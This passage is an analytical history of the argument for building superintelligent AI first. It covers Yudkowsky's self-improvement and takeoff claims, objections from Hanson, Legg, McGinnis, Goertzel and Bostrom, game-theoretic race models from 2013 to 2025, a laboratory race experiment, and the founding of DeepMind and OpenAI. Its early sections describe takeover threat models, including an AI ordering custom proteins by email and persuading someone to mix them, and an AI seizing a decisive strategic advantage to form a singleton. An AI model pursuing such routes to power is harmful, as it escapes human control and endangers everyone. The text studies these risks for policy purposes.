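Yudkowsky thought it most likely that the first AI past a certain threshold of self-improvement would decide everything. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split, so the reaction grew, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died out. Similarly, an AI depends on its programmers while each improvement leads to slightly less than one more. Once each leads to slightly more than one, the AI can keep improving without them, so years of slow progress may be a poor guide to what happens next.

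A fast mind would still need some way to affect the physical world. Yudkowsky imagined one path among many, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and persuades somebody to mix them, producing simple machines that can build better ones. He guessed that this might take a week, in which a mind running a million times as fast as a human's would have about 19,000 years of thinking time.

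A rival that reached the threshold a month later would then be too late. His precedent was the human species, which got all the technology because it was slightly ahead of its evolutionary relatives. A local strategy could therefore be enough, since later developers wouldn't all have to repeat the first group's success. But that group would have to succeed on its first attempt, and before a less careful project finished.

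He also considered what would happen if he was wrong about sharp jumps in intelligence. A safety method designed for slow-growing AI could fail disastrously on a fast-growing one, while a method strong enough for a fast-growing AI should also work on a slow one. If no jump came, his project could switch to a majoritarian strategy, helping most developers build Friendly AI. This reasoning is stronger as engineering than as politics, because by his own account a majoritarian strategy takes decades, and a group that spends those decades preparing to build the decisive AI itself isn't building the movement that strategy needs.

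Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had debated the institute's plan with Yudkowsky in its early years, argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that a small team working fast and in secret couldn't trust its own checks, however often it repeated them. Cryptographers have published security proofs for their whole field to examine, and years later found that a proof relied on a false assumption. One commenter replied that a large international project would have most of the same faults, including staff in a position to seize power, and would probably do no better. Dai's objection seems to me only partly right about technical checks, but it is hard to answer for the choice of goals, because a successful local project would choose them for a system that nobody could later overrule.

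### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that any project would get so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected. ("Foom" was their word for very fast self-improvement.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

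The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

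Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap is wider if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower if competitors share standards, buy from one another or can see what the leader is doing. One early form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out all the alternatives, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected leaks to continue.

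Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. An AI that improved its own reasoning would use the better reasoning to take its next step, whereas a better computer mouse doesn't give an engineer a better brain. He thought recursivity explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would accumulate more advantage than human teams with tools.

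If Hanson is right, being first loses its main benefit. A careful project might still build the first Friendly AI, but it couldn't use that AI to stop careless projects, which would finish soon afterwards. Its work would protect people only if other developers copied its methods or governments required them to, which is a majoritarian strategy. The project would also have less reason to be secretive or to hurry, since coming second would no longer mean losing everything.

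None of this makes AI safe, and if one bad system can do irreparable harm, having many developers at about the same level increases the danger. AI has so far advanced much as Hanson expected, at several companies that learn from one another. That is good evidence against a lone breakthrough, but weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research.

### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The essay explains why Yudkowsky gave up his earlier argument for going ahead at full speed. He had known since 2001 that Friendliness was a problem, but he hadn't felt that failure could happen. He had even mentioned the risk of a fundamental mistake and given reasons to tolerate it. In late 2002 he realised that this mistake would have been fatal.

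He concluded that somebody who doesn't know the rules should say, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He admitted that this was hard to say in his field, where researchers lose status quickly if they aren't ready to write code.

Legg took this to mean finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he called the strategy risky. He expected a group that followed it to finish too late, and he thought people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things.

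Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness research was AI research restricted to designs that would stay stable, not a separate part to finish first. Legg said this didn't change his point that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to build AI first or to affect humanity's future, because it was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Another reader replied that, in that case, everyone was doomed.

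Legg and Yudkowsky could both be right, since a careful group can be too slow to build advanced AI first, and a faster one can be careless enough to cause a catastrophe. Carl Shulman, who also worked on AI risk, wrote that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival isn't always a mistake, but that people go wrong when they apply this argument in a biased way. A project could easily do this by underestimating its own risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful project has a 10% chance of winning, and that its AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, compared with 90% for anyone else's. The total risk is 83%. If cutting precautions doubles the project's chance of winning but raises its AI's risk to 60%, the total rises to 84%. If the project wrongly believed its AI's risk would rise only to 30%, it would expect a total of 78% and cut precautions.

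Legg's point about concrete designs has held up well: Amodei's case for extra time now rests on having real models to study.

### McGinnis on bans and grants

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, agreed with Yudkowsky that relinquishment couldn't work but wanted governments to take part. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that if the United States gave up AI, hostile states would have more reason to develop it, because computing power brings military advantage. He expected a treaty to do worse than the efforts to stop Iran and North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons. His reason was that people could do AI research in a garage and there are many possible routes to powerful AI, while a bomb needs large facilities and relatively few technologies.

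He also explained why Joy's oath for scientists would fail. Many scientists would refuse it because they didn't share Joy's forecasts, and governments and companies would pressure those who took it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath couldn't tell which discovery would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

McGinnis therefore wanted the United States to fund friendly AI, whereas the Singularity Institute seemed to want the government to stay out. He thought officials knew too little to write requirements for such a system, or even to define what should win a prize. Instead, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose among research proposals, as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine, and fund projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. If the resulting friendly AI stayed ahead of other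 AIs, it could help prevent dangers from them.

McGinnis makes the case for being first on behalf of a country. He also supported American work on robotic weapons, and he trusted advanced industrial nations more than others to take the dangers into account. His grants would pay for capability research as well as safety research, so they could speed up the race they were meant to make safer. He was confident that programmers could cure an AI's indifference to people by having it weigh human values, but Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to do that. Nobody can now train a frontier model in a garage, so McGinnis's argument about verification is weaker than it was in 2010, though a cheaper way to build powerful AI would strengthen it again.

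### Goertzel on openness and an AI guardian

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. In their 2012 paper *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he and Joel Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee Friendliness, but thought developers could make it more likely. For example, they suggested teaching a young AI ethics through long interaction with people, and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also thought open development could be safer than secret development, partly because more people could examine the work.

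Goertzel and Pitt considered a ban infeasible, partly because it might come too late. They expected governments to act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that powerful AI was possible. By then the technology might be only a short time away, and a new arms-control treaty would take much longer. They recommended developing advanced AI sooner rather than later, together with a theory of its ethics, before better equipment let careless groups build it by brute force. In 2001, Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about faster chips.

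Whether openness is wise depends on who is right in the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. If progress spreads widely anyway, open projects also spread good safety methods. If the first project to pass a threshold wins everything, publishing the code helps the fastest group, which can remove the safeguards.

In another 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, Goertzel explored the idea of an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. This "AI Nanny" would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, including stronger AI, while helping to end disease and scarcity. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything a large majority of people would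 oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Yudkowsky had already pointed out that AIs capped at a fixed level of ability change nothing unless they can defeat uncapped AIs or prevent people from building them. Goertzel's guardian would meet this condition by policing the whole world, so its builders would need to solve much of the Friendliness problem before they could delay anything. They would also need to persuade everyone else to accept the surveillance, or impose it. Still, the proposal departs from the usual case for being first, because the first project would use its lead to postpone superintelligence rather than create it.

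### Bostrom on the size of a lead

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, examined how large a lead would have to be. He began with the speed of improvement, which he expressed as

dI/dt = O / R

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort going into improving it, weighted by quality, and *R* is its resistance to improvement. In one of Bostrom's examples, people supply a constant effort *c* and resistance falls as 1/*I*, so intelligence doubles every 18 months. Eventually the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everybody else does, which he calls the crossover point. Effort is now *c* + *I*, so intelligence grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. He offered this as an illustration, and other assumptions about resistance give slower growth.

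If the rise from human level to superintelligence took days or weeks, two projects would almost certainly not go through it at the same time, but if it took decades, several probably would. Bostrom compared these periods with the gaps between the first and second countries to develop six strategic technologies of the twentieth century. The gaps ranged from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about five years, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

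A six-month lead could be enough even if the rise from human level to superintelligence took a year. Suppose an AI takes nine months to reach the crossover point and three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is only six months in, three months short of the crossover. Bostrom accepted Hanson's point that followers can copy, but thought a follower could fall too far behind to use the leader's advances, like a cyclist who has dropped out of the slipstream.

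Bostrom also showed how a leading project could use its head start to work on safety. Suppose that the first project to make working computer copies of human brains has a six-month lead, and that the copies are cooperative, patient and run 100,000 times as fast as a living brain. They could work on controlling AI for 50,000 years of their own time before facing any competition. But this path carries the risks of both brain copying and AI, and he wasn't sure that it was safer overall.

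### Would the winner take over?

A project with a decisive strategic advantage could form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. The United States had a similar opportunity from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because opponents could have outvoted the Soviet Union.

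Bostrom gave several reasons why human groups hold back from seizing power. People rarely stake everything they have on a chance of doubling it, conquest kills people and is expensive, and conspirators have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A single AI might have none of these worries. A human group with a large enough technological lead would also lose less in a conquest, since it might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone.

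Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but it answered to the American government and, through it, to voters who made up about a tenth of the world's adults. He expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to succeeding. But he suggested that activists focus on cases where governments don't notice in time, because a few people can make the most difference there. He therefore thought it made sense to plan for a small project even if a large one was more likely to succeed first.

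### Collaboration and the common good

Bostrom thought that competition would push projects to neglect safety, and he illustrated this with a formal model of a race. Collaboration would reduce the hurry, free more resources for safety, lower the risk of war and let researchers share ideas about controlling AI. It would probably also spread the gains more widely. If 90% of people already belonged to the successful project, the members could bring everyone else up to their level by giving up no more than a tenth of what they had.

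He thought a joint international project might well come first if its rivals had to stay small to remain hidden. But a country that expected to win alone would be tempted to try, and a member might use the shared results to speed up its own secret project. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him because the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows.

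Bostrom proposed starting with a moral norm because formal agreements needed trust that didn't yet exist. Under this norm, which he called the *common good principle*, people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply this principle through a *windfall clause*, a promise that its owners would keep profits up to some enormous figure, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity as a whole.

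The principle applies to any project, whether it belongs to a company, a country or the whole world, and it doesn't specify who decides what benefits everyone. Bostrom wanted people to adopt it early, when no company could seriously expect to reach the threshold and a windfall clause would cost almost nothing. But a company that did reach the threshold would have far more to gain from breaking its promise, and might by then be too powerful for anyone to enforce it.

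## Mathematical models of the race, 2013 to 2025

In the technical report *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how far competing teams would cut safety if they all feared a disaster but each wanted to win. Bostrom described their race model the next year in *Superintelligence*.

### How much safety a lead buys

In the model, each team has a capability *x*, meaning how good it is at building AI, and picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

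A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe AI is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams in the model understand the danger and aren't reckless by temperament, so any corner-cutting comes from the competition.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

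(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing first place, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With more than two teams, Δ is the gap between the top two.

For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4, and so a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level slightly below 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking. Doubling the lead to 0.4, or halving the enmity to 0.25, raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

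So even a careful team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, and if it is barely ahead, it takes almost as few as a team that doesn't care about safety.

### More teams and more information

The formula covers one race with a known lead. To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on cutting corners.

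Extra teams tend to narrow the leader's advantage over the second-place team. If μ and *e* are both 1 and all capabilities are public, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams, 1/4 with three and 1/6 with five. The chance of disaster rises from 67% to 75% and then to 83%. Founding a new company to be the careful one adds a competitor, which makes the race more dangerous unless the founders also bring something the model leaves out, such as safety methods that rivals copy.

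An exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The finding that surprised the three researchers was that knowledge itself can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

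| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams take more care when they don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or spoil a victory they would have had anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a team that does so wins only if the other team is weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. If skill matters a lot, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so publishing capabilities increases the danger. The last row shows the opposite case, in which skill matters less and enmity is moderate.

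Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was close to reality in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that companies publish test scores for every major model. The three also warned that secrecy can destroy the trust that agreements need. They preferred to reduce enmity and the number of teams through joint projects, mergers and shared discoveries.

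### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the result partly a matter of luck. If two states' scores differ by *d*, the better one wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a difference of 0.2, the better state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit the better state always wins, and the formula min(1, Δ/*e*) returns.

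Luck usually makes the race safer, since cutting corners is less worthwhile when chance may cancel the advantage. It also changes the finding about information. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6. A state that can see it is far behind stops taking such risks, and this benefit outweighs the danger of close races unless small leads are nearly decisive.

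Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An honest and believable Soviet disclosure might have prevented that build-up. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the space race was close, and the Americans sped up. Both stories fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and nobody could have predicted them with the model without first judging how decisive each race was.

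Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests as well, each state's own caution protects it less, so both take fewer precautions. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies build and use powerful systems at once.

States' beliefs about *m* matter as much as its true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded excitement about rapid progress could lead states to cut safety for no benefit. Their example, excitement about language models when experts still put human-level AI decades away, has held up poorly, but their reasoning still applies. Anyone who expects recursive self-improvement to turn a lead of a few months into permanent control believes that *m* is very large, and so has a reason to cut safety even if that belief is false.

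### Safety research that backfires

Teams in these models can't decide to wait, but the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) can. Two states pass through three levels of knowledge about a technology over time. At each step, a state can wait or deploy any version up to the most powerful one it knows how to build. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. The risk disappears at the top level of knowledge, which gives states a reason to wait.

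Their main example has an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead of the other. What the states do depends on how dangerous it is to deploy the most powerful version available:

- Above a 20% chance of disaster, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the follower catches up, both deploy a weaker version that they understand better, with a 5% chance of disaster.
- Between 17% and 20%, the follower still waits, but both would deploy their most powerful versions if they drew level.
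- Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

If researchers reduce the technology's danger from 21% to 16%, two states that were waiting both rush to use it, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further improvements reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying as much as they can.

This complicates the plan to make the world safer by building AI first and publishing the safety methods, because a modest safety improvement may be enough to persuade a hesitant rival to deploy. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes hold back small advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making less powerful versions safer. They also find that publication is more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals deploy dangerous technology anyway. Withholding a safety method for current systems would probably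 do more harm than good, since frontier companies already release powerful models every few months. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a system that everyone is still afraid to release.

The percentages come from one choice of settings. The model often has several equilibria (combinations of strategies in which neither state gains by changing its strategy alone), and these figures describe the least risky one. Real states might settle on a riskier one.

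In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race can also be safer than one with a clear leader, the reverse of the 2013 result. A state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state slightly behind has to deploy something it barely understands or risk losing. It will deploy if it strongly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a fair chance of winning. If it is hopelessly behind, or doesn't mind losing much, it gives up, and then a wide gap is safer. Widening a lead can therefore lead a rival to give up or to take more risk, depending on how far behind it already is.

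Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a bargain for this situation. The follower promises not to pursue the dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects for weapons work. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower falls within certain ranges.

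### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when rules would improve matters. In its model, developers race through a series of rounds. Careful developers take precautions that lower their payoff. Unsafe ones skip the precautions and move *v* times as fast, but face a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Others start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better rather than calculate the best strategy in advance.

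Suppose the prize is close and far larger than everyday profits. Two careful developers share it at normal speed. Two unsafe ones share it *v* times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Caution is therefore better for the developers as a group if (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

Imitation leads to caution only at a much higher risk:

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

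The 3 comes from the two half-shares (the whole prize) that an unsafe developer wins against a careful rival, plus the one half-share it wins against another unsafe developer. A careful developer wins one half-share against another careful developer and nothing against an unsafe one.

If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be careful without rules. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful but end up cutting corners, so regulation helps. Below 33%, the speed is worth the risk to them, and Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would do harm. Adding competitors widens the middle range and shrinks the top one, because a single unsafe developer can win the race against many careful ones.

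If the prize is far off, everyday profits matter more, and careful developers usually do well. In some of these longer races, encouraging more risk leads to better outcomes in the model, because close monitoring stops developers from taking risks that would have been beneficial.

The claim that rules can do harm needs a large qualification, because Han and colleagues count only what happens to the developers. They checked that their results for a short race hold when racers share the damage among themselves, but they left out harm to anyone outside the race. A 30% chance that a product fails and ruins its maker may be acceptable in return for faster innovation, unlike a 30% chance of killing everyone else, yet the model would put both in the same range. Counting harm to outsiders would lower the level of risk at which society wants caution without making developers adopt it sooner, so the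 range in which regulation helps would grow.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, begins with a puzzle from finance. When an investment is irreversible and its outcome very uncertain, investors usually do better to wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan explains this with four quantities: the value *V* of a safe AGI, the chance π that it is safe, the loss *D* that each side suffers in a catastrophe, and the cost *I* of building it. If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first expects

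π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the side that lets its rival deploy first expects

−(1 − π)*D*

Both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the expected loss from it, (1 − π)*D*, cancels when each side compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, but it brings an expected net gain only if π*V* is greater than *I* + (1 − π)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two limits the suicide region, where each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

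In an invented example, the chance of safety is 60%, the prize is worth 100, each side loses 200 in a catastrophe, and building costs 5. Going first has an expected value of 60 − 80 − 5 = −25, while following has an expected value of −80. Each side would rather lose 25 than 80, so both race.

In Tan's model of the AI race, making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the competitors down, because waiting protects nobody. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first may avoid the war altogether, so the worse the war would be, the stronger the reason to hold back. He therefore doubts that a limited accident, often called a warning shot, would end the AI race unless governments responded by changing the incentives.

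The incentive to hurry is even stronger if each side thinks it is the safer one. Suppose each still gives itself a 60% chance of success but gives its rival only 40%. The loss from letting the rival go first is now 120, and the advantage of leading rises from 55 to 95. Tan calls the extra 40 the "saviour premium". It expresses algebraically the argument for building AI first, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI have the strongest motive to race. If the belief is true and the rival will deploy, acting on it reduces the danger. But when both sides hold the belief, both hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

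Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs. A side that keeps its promise while the other deploys gets no prize and still faces the catastrophe. His model doesn't support quite so general a conclusion. In the example, if neither side deploys, both get 0, which is better than −25. A side would therefore want to wait if it were sure its rival would, but it has no way to be sure. Tan partly accepts this, since he thinks a leader who could verify that its rival was far from deployment would "step off the ledge" and work on safety.

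His account of how such a pause would end is more convincing. As safety research raises π, deploying eventually becomes profitable in its own right. With these numbers, that happens when the chance of safety passes 68%, which still leaves a 32% chance of catastrophe. Both sides then have a reason to break the agreement. Tan adds that a follower who sees that the leader is about to finish may launch an unsafe system first.

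Tan's preferred remedies change the payoffs directly. One is liability, under which a developer would post money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. This cost falls only on the side that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. The December 2025 draft's formula for the necessary sum gives zero when the winner takes everything, which can't be right, because the suicide region exists without liability. A revised version sets the sum at 2*D*, the combined loss of both sides, which in the example is 400 for a prize of 100. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but argues that smaller sums would still discourage early deployment and that the rule suits accidents that people survive.

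The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause. If the loser received half of the gains, going first would bring no advantage. The revised version's formula gives about 48% as the share the loser in the example would need, far more than any company has promised to outsiders. It is also unclear who would make the winner pay, because Tan assumes that the winner dominates its rivals militarily and economically. He would combine sharing with verification, since verification alone does not remove the final sprint.

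### What the payoffs assume

No one has measured enmity, decisiveness or the value of a safe AGI, and several of the main results reverse when these numbers change. Publishing capabilities, catching up with the leader, and making the technology a little safer can each raise or lower the risk. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues, so this is their most dependable recommendation. But enmity is a fixed number in all three models, so they can't show how far joint projects or trust-building would lower it.

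The models also can't show whether a pause would work. Armstrong and colleagues gave their teams no way to stop, so their model is not evidence that teams would keep racing if they could stop. Stafford and colleagues allowed states to wait, and in parts of their model both states do.

The 2013 model assumes that every increase in a team's precautions lowers its score by the same amount. This is about right if the most important precaution is to leave a finished system unused for a year. But if customers want reliable systems, some safety work makes a product more competitive, and rivalry could then increase safety, as Anthropic hopes with its "race to the top".

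Perhaps the largest omission is disagreement about the danger. If the follower in the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, thinks disaster is impossible and takes no precautions, the leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 80%, and letting the follower win would make it certain. Supporters of being first have this situation in mind, and on these assumptions they are right that the careful team should stay in the race. Others would rather stop both teams, because disaster is still about 80% likely even if the careful team wins.

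### A laboratory race

Experiments can at least test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback, which applied if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player reached it only by choosing Unsafe in every round.

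The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A separate test of each person's attitude to risk also didn't predict how often that person chose Unsafe. These results count against the 2019 regulation model. At the same speed advantage of 1.5, its thresholds of 33% and 78% put the two groups in different ranges, and players facing 90% should have learned to be careful. This is only a loose test of the model because the games differ in length and payoffs.

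Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Most clearly, people reacted to their opponents. When a player was level with their opponent and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by roughly 80 to 90%. People who chose Unsafe at the start also tended to choose it more often later.

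The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just significant (*p* = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's opening move (*p* = 0.113). They hadn't registered either pattern in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm both.

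The setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the races that Armstrong and Tan describe, the loser suffers too, and a laboratory experiment can't reproduce stakes of that kind. Still, the players' tendency to respond to each other's moves is relevant to whether a company that holds back can expect others to follow. A Safe move made a Safe reply more likely, which is mildly encouraging, but a player who kept choosing Safe against an opponent who kept choosing Unsafe fell half a step further behind every round.

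## Companies founded on the argument and what they published, from 2010

People afraid of what powerful AI might do or who might control it helped found three of the leading AI companies: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The formal models leave this out because they assume the competitors already exist. Each company also tried a legal arrangement meant to stop its owners from misusing what it built.

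### DeepMind and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as he recalls in a post from DeepMind (2019). Two years before the company was founded, Legg had told Yudkowsky that a small, cautious group would probably finish too late. A company could at least hire more people and try more methods than the Singularity Institute. Legg still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview.

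Not all of DeepMind's backers shared his worry. Peter Thiel provided £1.4 million of the first £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*. In a 2009 talk at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, and the early investors earned a 5,000% return.

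As conditions of the sale, the founders had Google agree to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. For years, neither company would say who sat on the board. DeepMind's managers also negotiated for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says Google ended those talks in 2021. Hassabis told staff that a board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review their work instead, Fudzilla (2021) reported.

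Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind (2023) said the changes would speed up its progress. By 2026 the condition about military use had gone too. In *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Mowshowitz describes an agreement that lets the US Department of War use Google's models for almost anything it wants, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the company, tried to prevent the agreement and then resigned. Hassabis now wants a standards body inside the US government to oversee every frontier company.

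DeepMind's founders had leverage over Google only until they sold the company. After the sale, an ethics board could restrain Google only as far as Google allowed, and Google chose not to give up any legal control.

### OpenAI, from nonprofit to share sale

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit and the staff earning what a start-up might pay them. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from public records. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

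Altman thought someone would build powerful AI anyway, and he expected a different builder to do it better. The case for being first depends partly on those two claims, but also on how a second well-funded project would affect the pace of the first, a question he didn't ask.

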